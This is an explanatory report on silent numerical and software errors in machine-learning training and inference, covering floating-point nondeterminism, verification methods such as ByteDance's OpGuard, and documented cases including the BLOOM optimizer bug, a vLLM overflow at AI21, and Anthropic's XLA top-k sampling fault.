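# Errors and tampering in the low-level software of machine learning: documented cases and who checks for them

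## The software beneath a model and how its errors stay hidden

A machine learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps using example data. Evaluation scores the model on a test. Researchers usually describe the model in Python, but most of the work happens in other software, such as file readers, compilers and arithmetic libraries. Different groups maintain these parts and release them on their own schedules, and few of the people who train models read their code.

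Some faults in this software stop the job with an error message, but a silent error produces a wrong result without a crash, exception or warning. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent errors in training, mostly from public issue trackers, and sorted them by where the cause lay. User code and the training framework accounted for 32% each, mathematical operations for 12%, hardware and drivers for 12%, and compilers for 8%. The sample includes only errors that someone diagnosed, so it may well understate the share from the layers that are hardest to inspect. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a validation system used at Amazon. They tested the training of five recently released models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

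### One training step and one evaluation run

Suppose a team wants to train an existing language model further on the team's own text. The model comes in a file written in a serialization format, which is a convention for storing a model's weights and settings and reading them back. Training and serving programs often expect different formats, so software converts the weights before training and again afterward, and either conversion can drop or misread part of them.

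The text comes in separate files. A tokenizer splits it into numbered units called tokens, and the model reads and writes only these numbers. A data loader then reads the examples, shuffles them, sometimes alters them, and groups them into batches. In a large run, it also divides each batch among many processors. As Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, changing the number of parallel workers in a conventional data loader changes the order of the batches, so the same files can yield a different sequence of examples on a different cluster.

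Researchers describe the model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The framework calls the operations in order and computes the gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. Further framework code, such as DeepSpeed or Megatron-LM, splits large models across many graphics processors (GPUs). A compiler turns the model's description into the low-level code that the chip runs, often merging several operations into one to save time. Frameworks use shared numerical libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS and Intel's oneMKL, for basic arithmetic and linear algebra.

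The GPU kernel is the lowest layer of the software. It is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. In an early example in NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, the GPU adds two lists of numbers by starting one thread for each position in the lists, and each thread performs a single addition. The hardware beneath the kernel can also be faulty and give a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

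The forward half of the step produces one number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. The framework then works backward from the loss to compute the gradients, and an optimizer uses them to change the weights. Large runs repeat this step for weeks.

An evaluation run uses most of the same layers but does not change the weights. The evaluation harness is the code that runs a test on a model or program and computes the score. It puts each question into the expected form, extracts an answer from the output, compares it with the answer key and averages the results. A fault in the harness can produce a wrong score even when the model works correctly.

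All of these layers allow integrity checks, which test whether code, data or a result is what it should be and that nobody has altered it. The idea is simple for files but harder to apply to arithmetic, because two correct programs can give different results.

### Why correct programs disagree

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. Each addition rounds its result to a number the format can hold, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If 0.1 and 10²⁰ are added first, the sum has too few digits to record the 0.1, and adding −10²⁰ gives 0. The total is 0.1 if the two large numbers are added first, because they cancel before the 0.1 is added.

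The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers in the 16-bit formats common in training and evaluation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, a format whose next number above 1.0 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1.0 one at a time leaves the total at 1.0, because each is too small to survive rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result.

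A matrix multiplication consists of long sums, and software picks the order of addition for speed. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), libraries such as cuBLAS choose among many kernels based on the GPU's design and the shape of the matrices, so two GPU designs may use different kernels. A kernel may also divide its sums differently when the batch is smaller. Random timing between parallel cores explains less of the variation in results than people tend to assume. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and the same data, every result matched bit for bit. Timing does affect some kernels, including one commonly used for the backward half of a training step.

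Suppliers acknowledge that numerical results can vary. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU given identical inputs. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that a routine may return slightly different results from run to run, even with the same inputs.

A language model writes one token at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference in the last digits can change which one the model chooses and everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 settings. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard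 deviation was about 1 point, and 32-bit arithmetic nearly removed the spread on both. A bug that lowered the same model's AIME'24 accuracy by three points would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the GPU.

### Tolerance tests and bitwise comparisons

Programmers therefore usually compare results with a tolerance test, which accepts two results as equal if they differ by less than a set amount. The standard comparison function in PyTorch's *torch.testing* accepts a number when

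|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. For bfloat16 the defaults are 0.00001 and 1.6%, so if the expected value is 2.0, anything between about 1.968 and 2.032 passes. For 32-bit numbers the relative allowance shrinks to 0.00013%.

The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding, so a check can miss a bug with a smaller effect. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a debugging system for training runs at ByteDance, argues that no single tolerance works throughout a model. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug when it appears in a normalization constant. Raising the tolerance cuts false alarms, but it can also hide a few missing rows in a gradient.

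A bitwise comparison accepts two results as equal only if every bit matches. It needs no threshold, and the first mismatch shows where two runs diverge. Harmless differences must be removed first, so Zhou and colleagues fix the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of library kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their partial sums. They deliberately leave the timing of parallel operations uncontrolled. A correct kernel should give the same answer whatever the timing, so they treat any remaining mismatch as a sign of a fault, such as a race condition, in which the result depends on that timing. They traced one race condition to an embedding kernel in a ByteDance run.

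A framework's deterministic mode guarantees at most that a computation gives bitwise identical results when repeated on the same hardware and software. Results may still differ on another machine. To get identical bits from different makes of chip, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn had to rewrite the basic operations so that every processor adds in the same fixed order and rounds at the same points, which made them slower.

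Wen and colleagues use both methods. They require an exact match for anything that rounding cannot change, such as token numbers. For gradients, they measure how much correct runs differ and allow a difference of up to four times the larger of two noise measurements. In the runs they examined, steps with no known defect differed by up to 3.44 times the noise, and defective steps that failed the check differed by at least 4.35 times. The gap is narrow, and the 4.35 figure excludes any defect too small to fail the check.

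Both methods also need a correct result to compare with. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch by fuzzing (running software on many automatically generated inputs). Comparing CPU results with GPU results would have missed 30 of them. Such a comparison, however strict, can't detect a logic fault that behaves identically on both chips.

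### What the loss and the score leave out

Many teams rely on the loss, the size of the gradients and an occasional accuracy figure to detect errors. Each of these summarizes millions of operations in one number, so a fault on a single GPU or in a few rows of a matrix hardly changes it.

In 2022, a bug in the DeepSpeed optimizer went undetected for 10 days while Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs. According to Jiang and colleagues, the optimizer limited gradient size on only one GPU's copy of certain small layers, so copies that should have stayed identical drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal throughout, and the damage would have surfaced only when somebody merged the copies into one file. The developers noticed the bug while investigating a different error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced it at small scale, merging raised the loss on test data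 by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

Training can also partly compensate for a faulty component, because it adjusts the weights to whatever computation is in place. Wen and colleagues found that the software loading gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had swapped rows and columns in weight matrices of all 32 of the model's expert sub-networks. The matrices are square, so the swap didn't change their shape. The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load gives. The loss then fell, and the run passed the convergence checks, which tested whether training was stable but not the loss value itself. Anyone who knew the correct starting value would have seen the problem at step 0. In another case, a 16-bit format lost so many small updates that 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed kept their old value, yet the loss looked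 normal.

Experiments on hardware faults give a better idea of how far the compensation goes. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on these and on healthy machines. When they trained from scratch, the loss was nearly the same on both, but the weights moved steadily apart. When they adapted an existing model to question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on that task. Jumps in the middle of training had done no lasting harm. In *TrainSDC* (2026), large deviations after artificial faults in several components of a small language model also shrank as training went on. A model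 needs further training steps to recover, and few remain when a fault occurs near the end.

The monitoring can also be wrong. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), a study of Keras and TensorFlow, describes a bug that showed the user an incorrect loss but did not affect the loss used for training.

### From accidents to tampering

If an accidental bug survives for weeks in software that people are using and testing, the existing checks let that kind of error through. A check that misses a wrong number caused by accident will often miss one caused by tampering. Donaghy and colleagues make a related argument about whole training runs. Nobody can replay an ordinary run exactly, so nobody can confirm that the published recipe produced the published weights. This leaves room for undisclosed data, injected biases or backdoors (hidden behavior that a particular input sets off).

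This argument is about what could happen. A long-lived bug does not show that anyone has exploited the gap, or how likely that is. It may have survived simply because few people ran the affected code. Of the silent PyTorch bugs that Zhang and colleagues found, 74% had persisted for more than three years, which is some evidence that they were hard to notice but very little evidence about harm. Tampering also requires a person with access and a motive, and evidence about such people has to come from deliberate acts, such as the interference with training jobs for which ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024.

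To compare cases, it helps to know what went wrong, how large the effect was, how long it lasted, what caught it, and who was responsible for looking. Published accounts often cover these points unevenly. Two bugs may both last ten days, but if a routine check caught one and somebody found the other by chance, as in the BLOOM run, only the first is evidence that the checks work. Responsibility can be the hardest point to settle. Wen and colleagues traced 27 of their 61 problems to code that a framework depended on but that was not part of the framework itself. They also cite a study of deep-learning software in which half of the dependency bugs appeared in a different component from the one that introduced them.

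## GPU kernels: a race condition in a ByteDance training run

In 2018, PyTorch's developers introduced a race condition while making one of its GPU kernels more efficient. About seven years later, it affected a run at ByteDance that was training a model for images and text on roughly a thousand GPUs. Zhou and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Michigan, use the incident to introduce their debugging system, OpGuard.

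The kernel belongs to the embedding layer, which stores a large table with a row of numbers for each token in the language model's vocabulary. In the forward half of a training step, the model looks up the row for each token in the batch. In the backward half, the kernel computes the gradient, which indicates how those rows should change. The same token often occurs many times in a batch, so several threads may need to add to the same row, and the kernel has to coordinate them. This kernel didn't coordinate them fully, and with certain rare patterns of tokens, a few rows of the gradient came out wrong.

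The damage began on a single GPU, which held part of the table. The loss for that step did not change, because the forward pass had already finished. The optimizer then applied the bad gradient and wrote wrong values into the table. At the next step, the GPU read those values and passed its results to the GPUs that shared the layer with it. All the later layers then computed with slightly wrong numbers. By the time the loss first differed, most of the GPUs held bad data.

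At step 3080, the faulty run and a correct one had exactly the same loss. At step 3081, their losses were between 4 and 5 and differed by only 0.00001, or about two parts in a million. Their gradient norms, which measure the overall size of the gradient, differed by less than 0.000002.

An alert on the gradient norm went off after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers spent the next five days repeating the run with different settings and kernels, and made no progress. The symptoms appeared at different steps and in different layers each time. The developers also concentrated on the forward pass, where they saw the symptoms, but the fault was in the backward pass of the previous step. The paper is inconsistent about the alert, since its tables of cases list the gradient norm as clean and describe the symptom as a change in the loss. It also does not report how much the fault harmed the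 model. The harm may have been small, because the fault affected only a few rows under rare conditions.

### How OpGuard finds the first difference

Developers often compare a suspect run's loss curve with a trusted run's, but this gives little idea of why the two diverged. OpGuard compares the runs at thousands of points inside each step to find where they first differ.

OpGuard first runs both programs for a few iterations to choose the points at which to compare them. It looks for operations that any faithful implementation of the model has to carry out, such as a normalization or an attention block, because the data passing between two such operations should be the same whichever kernels produced it. Comparing whole layers would be too coarse to locate a fault, while comparing every low-level operation would turn up many harmless differences, since compilers and libraries freely merge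 and rearrange these operations.

During the full run, OpGuard records a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each operation. Saving the data itself would slow training about 3,000-fold. To make the fingerprint, a small kernel cuts the raw bytes into 32-bit words w₁, w₂, …, w_N and computes

F = w₁ ⊕ w₂ ⊕ … ⊕ w_N

where ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation. Each bit of F is 1 if an odd number of the words have a 1 in that position, so flipping any single bit of the data changes F. A random corruption has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving F unchanged. Averages and sums are much less sensitive. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted test data row by row, the fingerprint changed after one or two rows, but the ordinary statistics often needed tens or hundreds. They chose this fingerprint for its speed. It is not a cryptographic hash, and they designed it for accidental faults.

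The two records rarely match line by line, because one run may merge two operations or perform them in a slightly different order. A program pairs entries that agree on the operation, the shape and number format of the data, and the position in the cluster. It keeps the pairs in order and leaves doubtful entries unmatched.

OpGuard then finds the first pair of points where the data from the two runs are not bit-for-bit identical. It mostly compares fingerprints of the data, and compares the full data to confirm a suspected mismatch. The search for the cause can start at the first mismatch, since the runs agree at every earlier pair. Later mismatches are much less useful, because one wrong value changes everything computed from it.

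The embedding race returned in a later run, around step 1535. An early version of OpGuard did not yet cover the kernels that PyTorch launches automatically in the backward pass, so it flagged the next operation to read the damaged table, which was close enough for engineers to trace the fault. They added one line of code to intercept the embedding gradient, which made the run repeatable again, and one further test identified the kernel. By their estimate, this took them 15 minutes. Zhou and colleagues describe the PyTorch kernel as still in active use and don't mention a fix to PyTorch.

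### Results and requirements

ByteDance's engineers have used OpGuard to diagnose 20 faults in production, 11 of which the paper describes as long-standing. For 11 cases with reliable records, manual diagnosis took between four hours and 14 days from the opening of a ticket to a proposed fix, with a median of four days. The engineers estimate that diagnosis with OpGuard takes 5 to 30 minutes, but this covers only reading its output and confirming the faulty operation, not the reruns that produced the output. The time saved is probably large, but smaller than the difference between these figures.

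Five of the 20 faults were race conditions, including a second one in an embedding kernel that took eight days to diagnose by hand. Faulty hardware caused two others. A few look more like differences between acceptable implementations than errors. In one case, two versions of the same optimizer added numbers differently. In another, the network layout changed the order in which GPUs combined partial sums.

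Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and counted how many of the 20 faults it still located as precisely as before:

| Change to OpGuard | Faults located as precisely |
|---|---|
| 40 hand-placed comparison points | 2 |
| No control of randomness, tolerance of 0.001 | 7 |
| No control of randomness, tolerance of 0.00001 | 10 |
| Plain sum in place of the fingerprint | 14 |
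| GPUs forced to wait while OpGuard records | 16 |

The two tolerance results support bitwise comparison, but the test also removed the control of randomness, so it cannot separate the two effects. In the last test, the other four faults stopped occurring because the extra waiting changed the timing they depended on. TTrace, an older system that uses tolerances, flagged 11 of the 20 faults and narrowed each to about 46 kernels on average.

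All of this requires a second run that starts from the same saved state, with the same controls on data order, randomness and rounding. In nine of the 20 cases, the second run was a repeat of the first. A repeat can expose a race condition because the timing varies between runs and the result changes with it, but it can't expose a logic error that gives the same wrong result every time. To find that kind of error, engineers need a different implementation of the same model, and in four cases they used another training framework.

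The rule that a correct kernel gives the same bits whatever its timing would also be too strict for some programmers. Some kernels let threads add to a total in whatever order they finish, and their developers may accept the rounding differences in exchange for speed. In *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a forum post about a change other than the 2018 one, a user reports that some models stopped giving repeatable results after an upgrade. The user suspected a new kernel for embedding gradients and asked whether the change was intended. Without reading the code, it is hard to tell this kind of variation from a race that corrupts data.

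Most of OpGuard's checks slow training too much to leave on. Checking every operation nearly doubles the training time, and the standard mode adds 25% to 45%. Only a lighter mode for detecting faulty hardware, which adds about 1%, is fast enough to run all the time. Engineers therefore use the full comparison after somebody has noticed a problem and simpler tests have failed. They often rerun the job on fewer machines to save money, but this changes the timing and memory use, so a fault may still be there even if it doesn't reappear. OpGuard makes a suspected fault much easier to locate, but engineers still need some other sign of trouble first, such as the gradient-norm alert.

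### An integer overflow at AI21

AI21 Labs noticed a kernel fault because its training system happened to compute the same quantity twice. The company described the case in a post on March 25, 2026, which Plushcap's *March 2026 Summaries* (2026) summarizes. AI21 was training its Jamba 3B model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

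Systems of this kind usually use two programs. An inference engine, here the open-source vLLM, generates the answers in a step called the rollout. The training framework then recomputes the probability the model assigned to each token. Both programs use the same weights, so their probabilities should differ only by small rounding errors. AI21 found a larger mismatch, with error spikes in a structured pattern.

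The cause was a vLLM kernel for Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text they have processed. vLLM stores these summaries in numbered slots in a cache, and the kernel calculated each slot's memory address with signed 32-bit integers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion. When the cache had more than roughly 48,000 slots, the calculation overflowed, and the kernel wrote to the wrong place and corrupted other slots without raising an error. Engineers isolated the problem from the reinforcement learning system, tested different configurations until they had ruled out everything except the inference engine, and fixed the fault by changing two characters.

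The mismatch was a good clue because the training framework did not use the faulty kernel. A company that only served the model to users would have had no second set of probabilities to compare, and would have seen at most some odd answers. A team that has both sets will still dismiss the clue if it treats every gap between rollout and training as rounding error.

### Races that NVIDIA's checking tool did not detect

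Programmers can also test a kernel for races directly. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer monitors a running kernel for conflicting memory accesses and missing synchronization. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, describes a group of races that the tool did not detect.

A persistent kernel stays on the GPU and repeatedly loads a block of input into the same memory and processes it. On recent NVIDIA chips, separate hardware loads the blocks while the threads compute. The usual command that makes threads wait for one another does not fully cover this hardware, so the kernel needs an extra instruction, called a fence, before it requests the next block. Without the fence, the new block can overwrite the old one while some threads are still reading it. Several of the developers' kernels lacked the fence and occasionally produced wrong outputs.

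The developers then searched other codebases for the same pattern and fixed some instances in FBGEMM and torchao, two libraries that PyTorch users rely on for fast low-precision arithmetic. Most matrix multiplication kernels avoid the problem because the units that use the loaded data have their own fences, which programmers tend to know about. Some other kernels may be safe only because they contain a fence for an unrelated reason. The damage could have been worse, according to the post, which does not report how often the outputs were wrong or which models the faults affected.

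They attribute the missed races to a known gap in Compute Sanitizer's coverage of the loading hardware, which they understood NVIDIA planned to close in a later release. The post opens with the line "Probably no one really understands CUDA's async proxy," the part of NVIDIA's memory rules that governs this hardware. They could not work out whether a related setup step also needs a fence, because NVIDIA once included one in its documentation's example code and later removed it.

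Comparing two runs, as in OpGuard, can reveal a race without anyone having to understand these rules, but only if the race occurs in one of the runs. A rare race may not occur in either. The PyTorch developers were testing a fuzzing tool meant to make such races appear more reliably in small tests.

### How often kernel libraries give wrong results

Cases like these get written up because they are unusual. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly in *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, which covers problem reports from seven open-source libraries, including FlashAttention, Triton and NVIDIA's CUTLASS. They collected all 9,099 reports filed on GitHub between December 2015 and July 2026, kept the 3,181 closed reports that described a definite failure, and sampled 300 of these in proportion to each library's share. If a sampled report had no settled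 cause, they replaced it with the one nearest in date from the same library. Two of the researchers classified each report independently and agreed closely.

| What the user saw | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to install, load or start | 82 | 27.33% |
| Failure to compile | 73 | 24.33% |
| Crash | 63 | 21.00% |
| Incorrect functionality (wrong result) | 53 | 17.67% |
| Poor performance | 23 | 7.67% |
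| Hang | 6 | 2.00% |

In about three-quarters of the reports, the software would not start or stopped working in a way the user could hardly miss. Just over a sixth involved wrong results, some of which were also obvious. For example, an attention kernel in the xFormers library stored a count in a 16-bit integer, which overflowed on long inputs. This is the same class of error as AI21's, but the xFormers kernel returned "not a number" values, and in one image-generating program the pictures could come out black. The maintainers switched to a larger integer and added tests with long inputs.

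Other cases were much harder to see. One FlashAttention kernel gave exact results in the forward half of a training step but badly wrong gradients in the backward half. The user had given it a list of input blocks to skip, and the software did not keep that list for the backward computation. The gradients were all finite and plausible. A test of the forward result alone would have passed, and only comparing the gradients with a 32-bit reference revealed the fault.

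A FlashInfer kernel that picks the next token occasionally returned a token ID outside the model's vocabulary, even when only one token had a nonzero probability. The maintainer could not reproduce the error at first. The kernel used the same variable for the input and output of a library routine that required separate ones, and only some versions of NVIDIA's software used that routine.

The reference calculation can also be wrong. In another FlashAttention report, a user found that the kernel's gradients disagreed with a 16-bit reference. The gradients matched the same calculation in 32 bits, so the error came from rounding in the 16-bit reference.

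Gao and colleagues traced 39.67% of the 300 problems to the kernel libraries' own code, 27% to compilers and build systems, and 33.33% to the surrounding environment, such as mismatched versions of drivers and frameworks. The 60.33% outside the kernel code is a good reason to test whole installations, but it is weaker evidence about silent errors, because version mismatches and build problems often prevent a program from running. The study does not separately break down the causes of the 53 wrong results, and those causes may well be distributed differently.

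Closed GitHub reports also can't show how often kernels give wrong results in use. They leave out errors that nobody noticed, and their number depends on how many people use a library and how willing they are to report errors. The sample contains no open reports, so it leaves out problems that maintainers haven't solved. It also excludes the private kernels of large AI companies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing reports that lacked a clear cause may favor well-documented cases.

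This selection probably excludes races more than other faults, since they are hard to reproduce and therefore hard to explain. Only five of the 300 reports involved concurrency errors, and at least one of those errors visibly stopped the program. At ByteDance, races made up five of the 20 faults, but engineers turned to OpGuard for cases they had failed to solve by simpler means. The share of races among kernel faults in general is likely higher than 1.67% and almost certainly lower than 25%.

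## Compilers and numerical libraries: wrong token choices at Anthropic

In late August 2025, software on some of Anthropic's servers began to discard the most probable next token while Claude models were writing answers. The fault was in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, and had stayed hidden until Anthropic changed some of its own code. Nothing crashed, and the models' weights had not changed.

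Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers this fault and two others that overlapped with it. In one, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on August 31. In the other, misconfigured TPU servers put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Anthropic published no percentage for the compiler fault, so outsiders can't tell how common the wrong token choices were.

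### How a model picks its next token

The last layer of a language model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Almost every token is very improbable at any given point, but there are so many improbable tokens that one would occasionally be picked in a long answer. Estimates of very small probabilities are also unreliable, as the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* point out, so most systems discard the least likely tokens before picking. The most popular method is top-p sampling, which ranks the tokens from most to least probable and keeps them until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Anthropic usually sets this threshold at 0.99 or 0.999.

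Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.99 keeps the first three. If a fault removes the first token, the server chooses among the others, and the second token's chance rises from about 6% to 60%. That token may be a good word or the wrong digit in a calculation.

Claude models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits each of them across dozens of chips, which have to exchange data before the software can sort the tokens by probability. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens but may get some of them wrong. The errors should fall among the least probable tokens on the list, where they hardly affect the answer.

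### The mismatch and the hidden bug

Anthropic first saw a related problem in December 2024. At a temperature of zero, which turns off the random draw, the server should always pick the most probable token, but on TPUs it occasionally dropped that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to a mismatch in precision.

Claude models compute token probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The part of the TPU that handles them works natively in 32 bits, so XLA can make a program faster by converting some operations to 32 bits, which a setting allows by default. The extra precision would be harmless if every operation used it, but some operations used 32-bit values and others used 16-bit values, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable.

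As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability is 0.501, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5. One operation finds the maximum in 32 bits and records 0.501. The next operation finds no 16-bit value that reaches 0.501, so it excludes the most probable token. The mistake was to assume that both operations used the same precision; XLA was working as its developers intended.

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and improve the handling of tokens near the top-p threshold. They deployed the new code on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in XLA. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results and could omit the most probable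 token.

This bug was difficult to study because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behavior also depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers at ByteDance had similar difficulty with race conditions that disappeared when their recording tool slowed the GPUs down.

Anthropic notes that the short program it sent to XLA's engineers to demonstrate the bug gave correct results on a CPU. Comparing the operation's results on a CPU and the affected chip would therefore have exposed this bug, unlike most of the silent PyTorch bugs that Zhang and colleagues found.

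### Which models were affected

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4, about ten days after deploying it. Users' complaints about Opus 3 also fitted the bug, and Anthropic reversed the change there on September 12, about two and a half weeks after deployment. The engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change as a precaution. The bug did not affect customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

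Anthropic's public notices indicate that the faults were hard to separate. A September 9 entry on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two separate bugs and describes both as resolved. The second had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 between August 26 and September 5. On September 12 Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug, and by September 17 the company was describing three bugs.

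Outside researchers who tested Haiku 3.5 through Anthropic's own service during those ten days may have measured the faulty token selection along with the model. The weights had not changed, so checking them would not have revealed the difference. Nobody has published an example of a benchmark result that this bug changed.

### Why the evaluations looked normal

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also check some outputs by hand and deploy the change to a small group first. None of this caught the bug. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that writes one odd word can usually still reach the right answer, which is what most benchmarks score. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which is plausible because ordinary rounding differences can substantially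 change a score on a small test.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. The first complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. The complaints did little to identify the causes because three faults were producing different symptoms on different hardware, and a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing error much worse on August 29. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not see the answers people were complaining about.

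Complaints can also be misleading about which layer is at fault. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problems to three changes to the product itself and reports that the model's weights and the service that runs it were unaffected.

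Some engineers thought Anthropic had missed a simpler kind of check. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn on the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to check whether they were right. Hearn also objected that Anthropic's main response was to run more evaluations. Roune, who led the software work on Google's TPUv3, considers XLA the most thoroughly tested compiler in machine learning but thinks approximate top-k was tested too little.

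Hearn's criticism seems fair for this bug. A direct test could have compared approximate top-k with an exact sort and checked that the most probable token was always on the list. A failure would have been a much stronger signal than a slight fall in a benchmark. But the test would have caught the bug only if somebody ran it with the batch sizes and configurations that produced it, and many combinations gave correct results.

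Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to an exact top-k operation, which it had avoided because it was slower. During the investigation, the engineers found that the slowdown had become small. They also did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision and worked with the XLA team on the compiler bug. Anthropic then developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of a model, and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

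### Silent errors in torch.compile

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, records the operations in a Python program as a graph, simplifies the graph and writes low-level code for it. Other compilers, usually Triton for GPUs and GCC or Clang for CPUs, then turn this code into machine instructions. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the silent errors that torch.compile causes in compiled models.

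The researchers started with 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 on PyTorch's GitHub page that mentioned torch.compile. They removed feature requests and requests for help (581 issues), problems outside the compiler (379), and bugs with other symptoms, such as crashes (1,329). Of the remaining 253, they dropped 93 that PyTorch's developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 without a clear cause, which left 116 bugs. Two of the researchers made these decisions independently and discussed any disagreements.

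Li and colleagues also looked at 296 issues that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority over one year. Silent wrong outputs from torch.compile made up 57 of them, which is 19.2% of the total and 41.3% of the 138 issues that concerned torch.compile. Crashes in the compiler made up 58.

Wrong outputs are much less common among ordinary reports, where they account for 253 (16%) of the 1,582 issues about compiler bugs. Gao and colleagues found a similar share in GPU kernel libraries. The gap between 16% and 41.3% probably reflects how seriously PyTorch's developers take wrong outputs, so the higher figure doesn't mean that two-fifths of the compiler's bugs are silent.

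The 116 bugs fall into three main types, with ten left over:

| Type of bug | In the study | In the benchmark for testing tools | Caught by five existing tools | New bugs found by AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 23 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Operator | 44 | 33 | 17 | 7 |
| Memory | 39 | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 | 23 |

Graph bugs arise when torch.compile records a program incorrectly or reuses an old recording after the program's state has changed. One model was supposed to return the next number in a stored list each time it ran. The compiled version worked for the first few runs and then kept returning the same number, because the compiler had not tracked the model's position in the list.

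Operator bugs arise when the compiler breaks an operation into simpler ones or generates low-level code for it. The result may be wrong only for unusual settings or extreme values. In some cases the compiler used a formula that was mathematically valid but lost accuracy through rounding.

Memory bugs often involve two variables that refer to the same numbers. PyTorch programs can overwrite data in place to save memory, and a change made through one variable must then appear in the other. The compiler sometimes failed to preserve this link. Errors with in-place changes were the largest group in the study, with 25 cases. Other memory bugs came from wrong assumptions about the order of numbers in memory.

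The study's most serious example is a training run of OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A torch.compile bug kept the run from converging, meaning that training did not settle toward a good model. The compiler raised no error, but the bug's effect was visible during training, unlike that of the optimizer bug in the BLOOM run. Li and colleagues use OLMo to illustrate how much damage such bugs can do, but one run isn't enough to estimate how often such damage occurs.

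### What the testing tools missed

Researchers have built several tools that generate test programs for machine learning compilers. Li and colleagues ran five of them on 77 of the 116 bugs. They chose bugs they could match to a specific repair and reproduce in a released version of PyTorch without special hardware. Together the tools found 26 (33.8%). The best two, NeuRI and WhiteFox, found 12 each.

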